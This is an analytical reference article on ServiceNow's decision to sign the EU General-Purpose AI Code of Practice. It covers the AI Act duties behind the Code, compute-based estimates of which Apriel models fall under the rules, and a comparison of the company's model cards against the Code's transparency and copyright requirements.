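# ServiceNow and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

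## The Code of Practice and ServiceNow's decision to sign it

ServiceNow is a US software company. Large organisations use its cloud software for internal work such as running IT help desks, monitoring servers and networks, and handling employees' HR requests. ServiceNow reported about 8,800 customers and $12.9 billion of subscription revenue for 2025. It sells a suite of AI products called Now Assist (Fortune, 2026). Some of the AI in its products comes from other developers, including OpenAI, which announced in October 2026 that more of its models would be added to ServiceNow's products. ServiceNow also has a research group that trains its own small language models, the Apriel family.

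In the summer of 2025 ServiceNow signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that developers of AI models can follow to show that they comply with EU law. The little public material on the decision consists mainly of one short post by the company, its name on a European Commission list, and a mention in the trade press. Most of what the signature means has to be inferred from the law behind the Code.

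### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it deals with AI systems, the finished products that people use. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. These rules bind the provider, the company legally responsible for a model on the EU market.

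Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, can ask to see
- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, which the law identifies mainly by the amount of computing used in training. These providers must address larger dangers, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

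These articles set out what a provider must achieve but leave most of the method open. Article 53, for example, requires a copyright policy without defining what an acceptable one contains. The Code provides specific measures for meeting these requirements.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from about 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, puts the number of stakeholders at over 1,000, while the law firm DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) puts it at nearly 1,000. The AI Office ran the process, which missed its original target of May 2025. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, 23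 days before the AI Act duties it covers began to apply. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who belonged to one of the working groups, told TechInformed that the text was a consensus reached "under real time pressure" and a "best effort starting point".

The Code has three chapters and 12 commitments, very unevenly spread. The summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the outline:

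- **Transparency** has one commitment: to draw up documentation for each model on a standard form, keep it current, and supply it to the AI Office and to companies building on the model when they ask.
- **Copyright** also has one: to adopt and carry out a copyright policy, with measures on web crawling, infringing outputs and complaints.
- **Safety and Security** has the other ten, which cover the management of systemic risk from a written framework through to incident reports.

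The first two chapters correspond to Article 53 and so concern every provider. The third corresponds to Article 55 and, according to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), is relevant only to a small number of providers.

### What legal weight the Code has

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have both found the Code an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the Commission's confirmation on 1 August 2025 in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

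Because of that finding, a provider that follows the Code can point to its adherence when the AI Office asks how it meets Articles 53 and 55. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could in principle keep to the Code and still fall short of the Act. Refusing to sign does not remove any duty. A company outside the Code has to show compliance by other means, and the European Commission expects it to explain them, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one. It may also receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission undertakes to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code.

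The timetable has five dates that matter here:

- **10 July 2025:** the Commission published the Code.
- **1 August 2025:** the Commission released the first list of signatories.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties began to apply, with immediate effect for new models.
- **2 August 2026:** the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which include demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls.
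- **2 August 2027:** providers must have brought models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

During the Code's first year, signing it committed a company to duties that nobody could yet enforce. That period has ended, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

### How a company signs, and when ServiceNow did

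To sign the Code, a company fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 17 July, specifies that the signatory must have enough authority to bind the provider, for example a senior executive. There is no deadline, although the Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025.

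A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. It may also opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the Code's benefits for the matters those chapters cover. If the text changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version. Because the Code came out so shortly before the duties applied, the European Commission said the AI Office would not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it had yet to implement all of them. The AI Office would assume good faith and help the company implement the rest. The Commission set no end date for this allowance but tied it to the period "immediately after signing", so a company that signed in the summer of 2025 would have trouble relying on it at the end of 2026.

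ServiceNow signed the Code between 10 July, when it was published, and 4 August, when the company was one of 26 names on the European Commission's list. No copy of ServiceNow's form has been found, so the exact date and the name of the person who signed are unknown.

ServiceNow was almost certainly on the first list of signatories, released on 1 August. Kroet's Euronews article, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported 26 signatories that day. It names only some of them, and not ServiceNow, but the total matches the list of 4 August. Within days, TechInformed named ServiceNow as one of the companies on the newly released list. ServiceNow could have joined after 1 August only if another company had dropped out over the same weekend.

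ServiceNow has stayed on the list since. The European Commission's page showed 28 names in April 2026 and 21 in September, after eight had disappeared and one had been added. ServiceNow was there both times. Companies can withdraw whenever they like, so this is modest evidence that ServiceNow still stands by its decision.

### What ServiceNow said about signing

ServiceNow announced its signature in a website post titled "ServiceNow signs the EU AI Code of Practice". The post has no date or named author, and the only indication of when it was published is the "2025" in its web address. ServiceNow describes itself in the post as "one of the first signatories", and the Commission's list supports this.

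The post addresses customers and gives commercial reasons for signing. Organisations that use AI have to answer to regulators, boards and other stakeholders. A supplier that follows the Code must document how its models work, what data they use and what safeguards they have. Customers who deploy Now Assist can use this documentation to assess risks, prepare for an audit or answer questions about AI safety. ServiceNow does not mention the benefits that the Commission offered signatories, such as a lighter administrative burden.

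ServiceNow writes that it already keeps comprehensive model documentation, has copyright safeguards and regularly evaluates safety, and that signing the code "formalises these practices within an internationally recognised standard". It cites its model cards as support, which are documents that describe a model's purpose, limits and test results. It also names two products, AI Control Tower and Now Assist Guardian, which customers use to oversee their AI.

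However, ServiceNow also refers to "the standardised documentation we're developing", so its records were not yet all in the form it was promising customers. This isn't improper, given the AI Office's allowance for new signatories, but ServiceNow gives no completion date in the post.

ServiceNow's post also describes the Code loosely. It lists four practical measures: model documentation, tracking where data comes from, structured risk assessment, and detecting and mitigating bias. Model documentation is the core of the Transparency chapter, whose standard form includes entries for data sources and bias mitigation. Structured risk assessment, however, belongs to the Safety and Security chapter, which is aimed at the most advanced models. A customer could easily conclude from the post that the Code requires every signatory to run such assessments, which it does not. The post's phrase "internationally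 recognised standard" is also generous for a document whose legal function is to show compliance with one EU law.

ServiceNow's signature is also only loosely connected to Now Assist, because the Code covers models, while Now Assist is a suite of products, and some of the models in ServiceNow's products come from other companies. The model card for version 2.0 of what ServiceNow calls its own Large Language Model identifies it as gpt-oss-120b, a model developed by OpenAI that ServiceNow uses without further training. ServiceNow's signature is not by itself evidence of how another company built its model.

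The post contains no criticism of the Code or of the AI Act. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, both attached public reservations to their decisions to sign. One plausible reason for the difference is that ServiceNow sells software for governing AI, and stricter expectations placed on its customers help create demand for it. This is an inference, and the company has not said so.

### Other statements, and what is missing

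No other statement by ServiceNow about the Code has turned up. The closest is a guest article in Irish Tech News by Adam Spearing, the company's head of AI innovation for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He writes at length about the AI Act and the pressure it puts on organisations, and argues that they should build governance into their workflow software from the start, but he never mentions the Code. He focuses on companies that use AI, and the one provision he cites, Article 72, is about monitoring high-risk systems.

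In December 2025 ServiceNow's general counsel, Russ Elmer, wrote a post about an ISO certification for the company's management of AI. In it, ServiceNow describes risk reviews, data governance standards and "AI stewards" who oversee individual projects. This partly supports the claim of existing practice, but it covers company procedures and doesn't show what ServiceNow has recorded about any particular model.

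ServiceNow also adheres to a separate voluntary EU code on data protection in cloud services, and the two are easy to confuse. SCOPE Europe, an outside body, checked ServiceNow's declaration of adherence to that code and published the result. Its *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026) confirms adherence until July 2027 and covers AI Agents and AI Control Tower, among other services. No comparable published check of ServiceNow's adherence to the General-Purpose AI Code has been found, although the company's announcement refers to "verifiable standards".

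Roughly 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, took part in developing the Code, but no evidence has emerged that ServiceNow was one of them, and the company does not claim in its post that it was. It is also unclear whether ServiceNow joined the Signatory Taskforce, a forum chaired by the AI Office where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports only that most signatories joined.

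ServiceNow's announcement does not name Apriel or any other model for which the company considers itself the provider. The European Commission's list does not show whether ServiceNow has a model that the rules cover, because the Commission opened the Code to potential future providers as well as current ones.

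## Which ServiceNow models the rules cover, and whether the safety chapter applies

ServiceNow has published enough about how it trained its Apriel models to estimate which ones the rules cover. Apriel 5B, the first model in the family, is just over the European Commission's threshold for a GPAI model. ServiceNow is probably not responsible under these rules for the Apriel models it is known to run in its products, because it built them on another company's model and added relatively little training. It probably is responsible for Apriel-1.5, an open release from September 2025. All Apriel models are far below the level at which the safety chapter applies.

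### The Commission's tests

The AI Act defines a GPAI model by its generality, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, therefore rely largely on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Three thresholds matter here:

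- A model counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video.
- A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.
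- Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk.

The 10^23 threshold is only indicative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above it can fall outside the rules if it lacks generality, and a model below it can be covered if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind the courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A modifier that crosses its own threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data.

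The model must also be on the EU market. The European Commission includes models offered for download, through a cloud service or as part of an application, so a model that customers use only inside Now Assist can qualify.

ServiceNow gives no compute totals for Apriel, so the totals below are this reference's own estimates. Where possible they use a standard approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

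Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

| Model | Released | Starting point | Compute added by ServiceNow (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apriel 5B | March 2025 | None | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
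| Apriel Nemotron 15B | May 2025 | Mistral NeMo | 1.5 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Apriel 13B | September 2025 | Mistral NeMo | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Apriel-1.5 | September 2025 | Pixtral-12B | Up to about 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Apriel-1.6 | December 2025 | Apriel-1.5 and its training recipe | About 3.6 × 10^22, before fine-tuning | 3.3 × 10^22 |

### Apriel 5B

ServiceNow trained Apriel 5B from scratch. The model has 4.8 billion parameters, according to *Apriel 5B*, a post by Lambda, the cloud company that supplied the computers. ServiceNow's model card, *Apriel-5B*, reports that the model was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × 4.8 billion × 4.5 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 30% over the 10^23 threshold.

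That margin is thin enough to need a second check. ServiceNow also reports that training took about 91,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. An H100 can perform just under 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision ServiceNow used, so 91,000 hours at full speed would come to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Real training runs achieve only part of that, and the formula's answer implies 40%. This is plausible, because ServiceNow's *The Apriel model family* reports a processing speed for the company's training software on a 7-billion-parameter model that works out at about 44% of peak. The true total would be under 10^23 FLOP only if the chips averaged less than about 31% of their peak.

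These figures cover the base version. ServiceNow trained the Instruct version further, which can only raise the total.

Because Apriel 5B came out in March 2025, ServiceNow has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. When the company signed the Code in the summer of 2025, Apriel 5B was the only Apriel model the rules clearly covered, and the deadline was two years away.

### The models built on Mistral NeMo

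ServiceNow based its next two models on Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), ServiceNow's paper on the larger of the two, describes the method. The team duplicated some of NeMo's layers to make a bigger model, then trained it on 100 billion tokens to make the new layers useful and on another 68 billion tokens, mostly worked examples of reasoning. ServiceNow's *Small Language Model (SLM) Model Card (v2.0)* lists the same two token counts for Apriel 13B.

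For Apriel 13B, the formula gives 6 × 13 billion × 168 billion, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is around 40% of the fallback threshold. For the 15-billion-parameter version, it gives about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The fallback is probably the right test, since Mistral has not released NeMo's training data and an outsider would struggle to work out the original compute. The real figure probably wouldn't change the result. Apriel 13B would cross the one-third threshold only if Mistral had trained NeMo on fewer than about 550 billion tokens, roughly an eighth of what ServiceNow used for the much smaller Apriel 5B.

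The estimate leaves out some compute. After the two counted stages, ServiceNow fine-tuned Apriel 13B on about 2.7 million examples and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and software rewards the good ones. The company also used synthetic data for training, which takes compute to generate. The Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards the total.

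To reach the threshold, these extras would have to use as much compute as training on another 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning alone would use that much only if every example filled the model's 32,768-token window and ServiceNow trained on the whole set three times. That is unlikely, because about 1.1 million of the examples contain no reasoning trace and are probably much shorter. ServiceNow gives no compute figures for the reinforcement learning or the synthetic data, so Apriel 13B is probably, but not certainly, below the threshold.

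If so, Mistral remains the provider of the underlying model, and Article 53 places no duties on ServiceNow for its modifications. This matters because these are the models in commercial use. ServiceNow lists Now Assist skills and agents as using Apriel 13B, and it has described Apriel Nemotron 15B as in production.

ServiceNow may see its own position differently. It mentions in the Apriel 13B card that it signed the Code, which would be odd if it considered the model outside the rules. But it enters "Not enough information" in the field for the model's EU market release.

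### Later Apriel models

Apriel-1.5 is the hardest case. ServiceNow released it in September 2025, too late for the grace period. *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (Radhakrishna, Tiwari, Shukla et al., 2025) describes how the team started from Pixtral-12B, a Mistral model that handles images and text, enlarged it from 40 layers to 48, and trained it further in several stages. The paper gives the proportions of the data but no token totals, so the formula can't be used.

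Training compute can also be estimated from hardware figures. ServiceNow's model card *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* reports 640 H100s running for seven days, or 107,520 chip-hours, which is more than Apriel 5B took. At Apriel 5B's rate of work per chip-hour, the total is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the fallback threshold. The total would be below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than 9% of their peak speed.

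This estimate may well be too high. ServiceNow made Apriel-1.6 by the same overall process with an expanded data mix, and *Apriel-1.6-15b-Thinker* (2025) reports that the main training took roughly 10,000 hours on NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this training would have used only about 9 × 10^22 FLOP even at full speed. At 40% of full speed, it would have used 3.6 × 10^22, barely over the threshold. ServiceNow does not specify which stages the seven days for Apriel-1.5 cover, and the chips may have spent part of that time on less efficient work.

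It is also legally uncertain whether the fallback applies, because it does so only if ServiceNow can't find out or estimate Pixtral's training compute. If Pixtral took more than about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 6.4 trillion tokens, one third of that would exceed even the high estimate for Apriel-1.5. Radhakrishna and colleagues don't report Pixtral's training compute.

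ServiceNow is more likely than not the provider of Apriel-1.5, with duties limited to its own modifications. Apriel-1.6 is close to the threshold on its main training alone. ServiceNow then fine-tuned it with four passes over 2.4 million text examples and added reinforcement learning, so it is probably over the threshold too.

In 2026 ServiceNow published another model derived from Apriel-1.6. The new model lets users trade accuracy for speed. ServiceNow's *SuperApriel-15B-Instruct* reports training on 266 billion tokens in a first stage and 60 billion in a second. The formula gives about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, but it fits this training badly because ServiceNow ran a second model as a teacher in the first stage and kept some of the parameters fixed in the second. The one-third test is also less useful when a company modifies its own model. If ServiceNow is the provider of Apriel-1.6, it is hard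 to see how it could avoid being the provider of this model too.

The status of Apriel 2.0 is unknown. ServiceNow (2025) announced it on 28 October 2025 as a model "built on NVIDIA Nemotron", the chipmaker's family of open models and datasets. The company expected to have it in production by the first quarter of 2026, for customers in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Neither confirmation of a release nor any training figures have turned up. This gap is significant because Apriel 2.0 was meant for the customers most likely to ask about compliance.

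### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. The European Commission sets three conditions for the exemption:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, without monetisation.
- The model's weights (its trained parameters), its architecture and information on its use must be public.
- The model must not have systemic risk.

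A provider that meets these conditions does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. In either case, it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

ServiceNow has released Apriel 5B, Apriel-1.5, Apriel-1.6 and SuperApriel under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, and put their weights online, so all four appear to qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Open Source AI Index's *Apriel* (2026) confirms that the weights and training code for Apriel-1.6 are public, but records no information on its training data. This gap does not disqualify the model, because the exemption's conditions do not mention training data. The exemption removes much of the paperwork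 for these models, but ServiceNow must still publish a summary of their training data, the area where it has disclosed least.

ServiceNow lists Apriel 13B's licence as Apache 2.0, which is also an open-source licence, but gives the ServiceNow Platform as the only method of distribution. If customers can only reach the model through a paid platform and nobody can download the weights, the model doesn't meet the second condition, and the Commission could also object that ServiceNow is monetising access. ServiceNow would then need to rely on the compute threshold, rather than the licence, to stay outside the documentation duties.

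### Models from other companies

The March 2026 version of ServiceNow's *Third-Party Model Card* lists 11 models: four GPT models from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google and four Claude models from Anthropic. ServiceNow says it offers them without training, fine-tuning or otherwise modifying them. The list has probably changed since then, given OpenAI's October 2026 announcement.

In the card's "Model Provider" field, ServiceNow enters Microsoft Azure for the GPT models and "AWS Anthropic" for Claude. Azure and AWS are the Microsoft and Amazon cloud services through which ServiceNow reaches the models. The AI Act defines "provider" differently, as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Under that definition, the providers are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. ServiceNow builds AI systems on their models and is one of the companies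 entitled to receive their documentation.

ServiceNow isn't the provider of gpt-oss-120b either, even though it presents the model as its own Large Language Model, because it didn't develop the model or have someone else develop it.

ServiceNow's *Text-to-Text SLM Model Card* describes an older model that ServiceNow did change. The November 2024 model is based on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and supported Now Assist Guardian, one of the two oversight products that ServiceNow cites in its announcement about the Code. ServiceNow fine-tuned it on its own and synthetic data but did no further pre-training, the bulk training on large amounts of text that gives a model its general abilities. Crossing even the fallback threshold would have taken nearly 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning, four times the total for the two main training stages of Apriel 13B. Meta is therefore still the provider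 of the underlying model, and it refused to sign the Code.

### The Safety and Security chapter

A company that signs the third chapter of the Code makes ten commitments:

1. Write a framework for managing systemic risk, and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the systemic risks that a model could pose.
3. Analyse each risk, including by testing the model.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.
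5. Build in safety measures throughout the model's life.
6. Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Report to the AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep further records, and publish summaries where necessary.

The legal duties behind them apply only to models with systemic risk. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is almost 80 times the compute used for Apriel 5B (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) and about 65 times the high estimate for Apriel-1.5. Adding the compute that Mistral spent on the original models would not bring the total up to the threshold, because a 12-billion-parameter model would need about 140 trillion training tokens to reach it, some 30 times as many as Apriel 5B had.

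The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It is very unlikely to designate Apriel. Radhakrishna and colleagues report that Apriel-1.5 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 68, and the leading models have improved a great deal since then. Although ServiceNow markets Apriel as having "frontier-level" reasoning, it describes its lab in the model card as having "a tiny fraction of the compute" available to frontier developers.

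ServiceNow therefore has no legal duty under Article 55 to assess Apriel for systemic risk. Radhakrishna and colleagues write that the Apriel-1.5 release put performance first, with "safety mitigations included but not pursued to the same depth". A provider bound by the safety chapter would struggle to justify those priorities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic bear any Article 55 duties for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models in ServiceNow's products.

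A company without a systemic-risk model can still sign the safety chapter, but it must then name the models to which it will apply the commitments. No public record shows that ServiceNow did so. The European Commission's list shows that xAI signed only this chapter, but not whether companies like ServiceNow opted into it. ServiceNow names no chapters in its announcement and describes itself only as a signatory in the Apriel 13B card. The closest hint that it opted in is the announcement's reference to "structured risk assessment", which is too vague to count as a commitment for any particular model. Unless ServiceNow named a model on its signature form, which is not public, its signature commits it in practice only to the transparency and copyright chapters.

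## What ServiceNow must do on transparency and copyright, and what it has published

The public cannot see most of the work behind the transparency and copyright chapters, because signatories keep records and show parts of them only to people entitled to ask. Outsiders can check ServiceNow only on the few items the rules make public and on what it volunteers in its model cards. Those cards became more informative after ServiceNow signed the Code, but no summary of training content has been found for Apriel-1.5, the ServiceNow model that most clearly seems to require one already.

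### The Transparency chapter

Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, divide the chapter's single commitment into three measures:

- **Drawing up documentation.** By the time a signatory places a GPAI model on the EU market, it must have recorded everything that the Model Documentation Form asks for. It may use another format if the content is the same. It must update the record when the model changes, and keep old versions until 10 years after the model reached the market.
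- **Providing it.** The signatory must publish contact details for requests. It must give companies that build on the model their share of the documentation without waiting for a request, and answer their further questions within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. The AI Office sets its own deadline in each request.
- **Looking after it.** The signatory must check the records for quality, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended changes.

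The form specifies who may see each entry. These are some examples:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates, original model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for dealing with bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
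| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |

National authorities get information through the AI Office, which must give a legal basis and a purpose when it requests it. Everyone who receives documentation must keep trade secrets confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it.

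The last column applies only to companies that build their own AI systems on the model. A bank that only uses Now Assist isn't one of them, so the Code gives it no right to this documentation. ServiceNow makes a commercial promise that goes further than the Code by offering customers "consistent documentation based on Code of Practice standards".

The form also requires less than ServiceNow's description of the Code suggests. For what the company calls "data provenance and lineage tracking", providers tick boxes for the types of source and describe how they obtained the data. For "systematic bias detection and mitigation procedures", they describe the methods they used, "if any", so a provider that used none could say so and still complete the form.

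The Transparency chapter may currently require nothing of ServiceNow for the Apriel models whose details are public. The open-source exemption appears to cover the models ServiceNow has released for download, and ServiceNow probably isn't the provider of those in its products. Apriel 2.0 could change this if ServiceNow has put it into service and kept its weights private.

### The Copyright chapter

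The Copyright chapter has no general exemption for open-source models. It builds on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. A company may copy works for this purpose if it has lawful access to them and the rightsholder hasn't opted out. The chapter, as published by the European Commission, has five measures:

- **Policy.** The signatory must set out its copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages it to publish a summary.
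- **Lawful access.** Its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, must not get around paywalls or similar barriers. They must also skip websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
- **Opt-outs.** Its crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs. The signatory must publish information about the crawlers it uses.
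- **Outputs.** It must take proportionate technical steps to stop its models reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and must prohibit infringing uses in its terms. For an open-source model, a warning in the documentation is enough.
- **Complaints.** It must give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically, and must deal with complaints within a reasonable time.

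The question of which opt-outs count besides robots.txt took longer to settle. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reported in December that the Commission was still consulting on it.

The measures on access and opt-outs apply only to crawlers that a signatory runs or has someone run on its behalf. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised this restriction in the Code's third draft, calling it "rather curious" because the Act requires a policy covering copyright law as a whole. The final text keeps the restriction and adds that copyright law, including opt-outs, still applies when a signatory uses content that third parties scraped. However, it includes no method for checking a dataset the signatory has downloaded.

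ServiceNow says it does no crawling. If so, the two most detailed measures barely apply to it. The main copyright question about Apriel is where its ready-made datasets came from, which the chapter leaves to general law.

### The public summary of training content

Rightsholders who want to know what went into a model can consult the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every GPAI provider to publish. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. Because this duty comes from the Act rather than the Code, it applies to both ServiceNow and Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

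The template has three parts: general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and how the provider handled opt-outs and illegal content. A provider must name the large public datasets it used. If it scraped websites itself, it must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they collected from, although smaller companies can list fewer.

According to the European Commission, the provider must publish the summary in a clearly visible place on its website by the day the model reaches the EU market. The summary must also accompany the model wherever the public can get it. Apriel 5B has its grace period, but if ServiceNow is the provider of Apriel-1.5 and Apriel-1.6, it had to publish a summary for each as soon as it placed that model on the EU market.

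The maximum fine for breaching this duty is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For ServiceNow, 3% of 2025 subscription revenue alone would be about $390 million, though a fine near that amount would be surprising for a missing summary of a small open model.

### How ServiceNow's model card changed

ServiceNow published one model card for the small language model in its products before it signed the Code and another afterwards. The first, the *Small Language Model (SLM) Model Card* of May 2025, covers a 12-billion-parameter model based on Mistral NeMo. The second covers Apriel 13B, which followed in September.

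The May card describes the training data only by type, and it names the qualities ServiceNow measured but gives no scores. The September card gives token counts and test results, including some unfavorable ones. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, Apriel 13B scored 16.1, compared with 33.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

ServiceNow also added several items to the September card that correspond to the EU's paperwork:

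- a section headed "Summary of Training Content"
- the date of the most recent training data, 1 August 2025
- statements that the company respects opt-outs and robots.txt
- a field for the model's EU market release
- a sentence stating that ServiceNow has signed the Code.

ServiceNow seems to have been reworking its model cards around the time it signed the Code. ServiceNow's *Inferred CSAT & Factors LLM* describes a model, released on 24 July 2025, that predicts customer satisfaction from support conversations. Several of the card's fields, including release date and licence, are labelled "(GPAI)". This fits the announcement's mention of standardised documentation still in development.

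ServiceNow probably wrote the new section in the September card with the template in mind, though the section is not a completed template. It covers nearly the same categories of data. The sentence about signing the Code looks out of place in a passage on training data, but the template includes a question about signing.

| What the template asks for | What the September card gives |
|---|---|
| Provider's contact details | Nothing |
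| Date of EU market release | "Not enough information" |
| Amount of training text | 168 billion tokens in the two main stages, plus about 2.7 million fine-tuning examples |
| Latest date of data collection | 1 August 2025 |
| Names of large public datasets | Mostly types of content, with StackExchange as an example |
| Private datasets | None, although the card mentions "internal collections" |
| Data from the provider's own crawlers | None |
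| User data | None |
| Synthetic data and the AI models that generated it | Synthetic data, with no generating model named |
| How the provider respected opt-outs | A general statement |
| Removal of illegal content | AI models screen the data and remove what they flag |

ServiceNow probably had no duty to publish a summary for Apriel 13B, so the card's departures from the template are not necessarily a breach. But they make the card less useful to rightsholders, who can't tell from it whether a particular dataset contains their work.

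### Web content without web crawling

The September card appears to contradict itself. It states that the first training stage used "high-quality web content", which someone must have collected from the web, but also that ServiceNow used no "crawled or scraped data".

The likely explanation is that ServiceNow downloaded datasets that other organisations had compiled from the web. The template treats such datasets as a separate category from a provider's own crawling. For example, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a completed template for the open Apertus models, lists FineWeb-2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC as publicly available datasets, although both were made from the Common Crawl archive of web pages.

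On that reading ServiceNow's statement is true in the template's sense, but a publisher could easily take it to mean that Apriel 13B was trained on no scraped articles, which the card doesn't establish. The promise to obey robots.txt also has little effect, because ServiceNow runs no crawlers. It matters more whether the compilers of its datasets respected opt-outs, and whether ServiceNow checked. The Swiss National AI Institute says it removed pages from crawls going back to 2013 if their websites had opt-outs in place in January 2025. ServiceNow describes no comparable step.

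The card's account of private data is also unclear. ServiceNow denies using private datasets, but under "Publicly Available Datasets" it lists "internal collections" and "proprietary components". These may be harmless, such as material its own staff wrote, but they aren't public datasets in the ordinary sense. In its privacy statement, ServiceNow reserves the right to train models on customer data if the customer has agreed. That doesn't contradict the card, where ServiceNow specifically denies using user data for Apriel 13B. The specific denial is better evidence about that model than the general permission.

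### Context length and safety testing

The September card says the model can handle up to 64k tokens of input and output combined, but it also says they share a context window of 32,768 tokens. These figures conflict because the combined total can't exceed the shared window. The 64k figure may be what the model could handle, and 32,768 what ServiceNow's service allows. ServiceNow makes that distinction in its customer-satisfaction card, where the model accepts 32k tokens and the service caps them at 6k. Or someone may have added a 32k input limit to a 32k output limit. The May card was clearer, with a single 32k window and a worked example.

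The September card also has smaller inconsistencies. It describes 124 relevant questions for a test of database queries, then reports results for 129. It says that all evaluation data came from public or synthetic sources, but describes this test as based on a "real-world" HR dataset of unspecified origin. These inconsistencies aren't serious, but the Code calls for signatories to control the quality of their documentation.

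The September card's omission of safety testing is more important. According to the May card, ServiceNow tested its model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), role-playing exploits and attempts to gain unauthorised access. Neither card reports safety results, so customers lost only a description of the testing. The Model Documentation Form has no entry for safety testing, so the omission doesn't conflict with the Transparency chapter. But the September card contains nothing to support the "regular safety evaluations" in ServiceNow's announcement.

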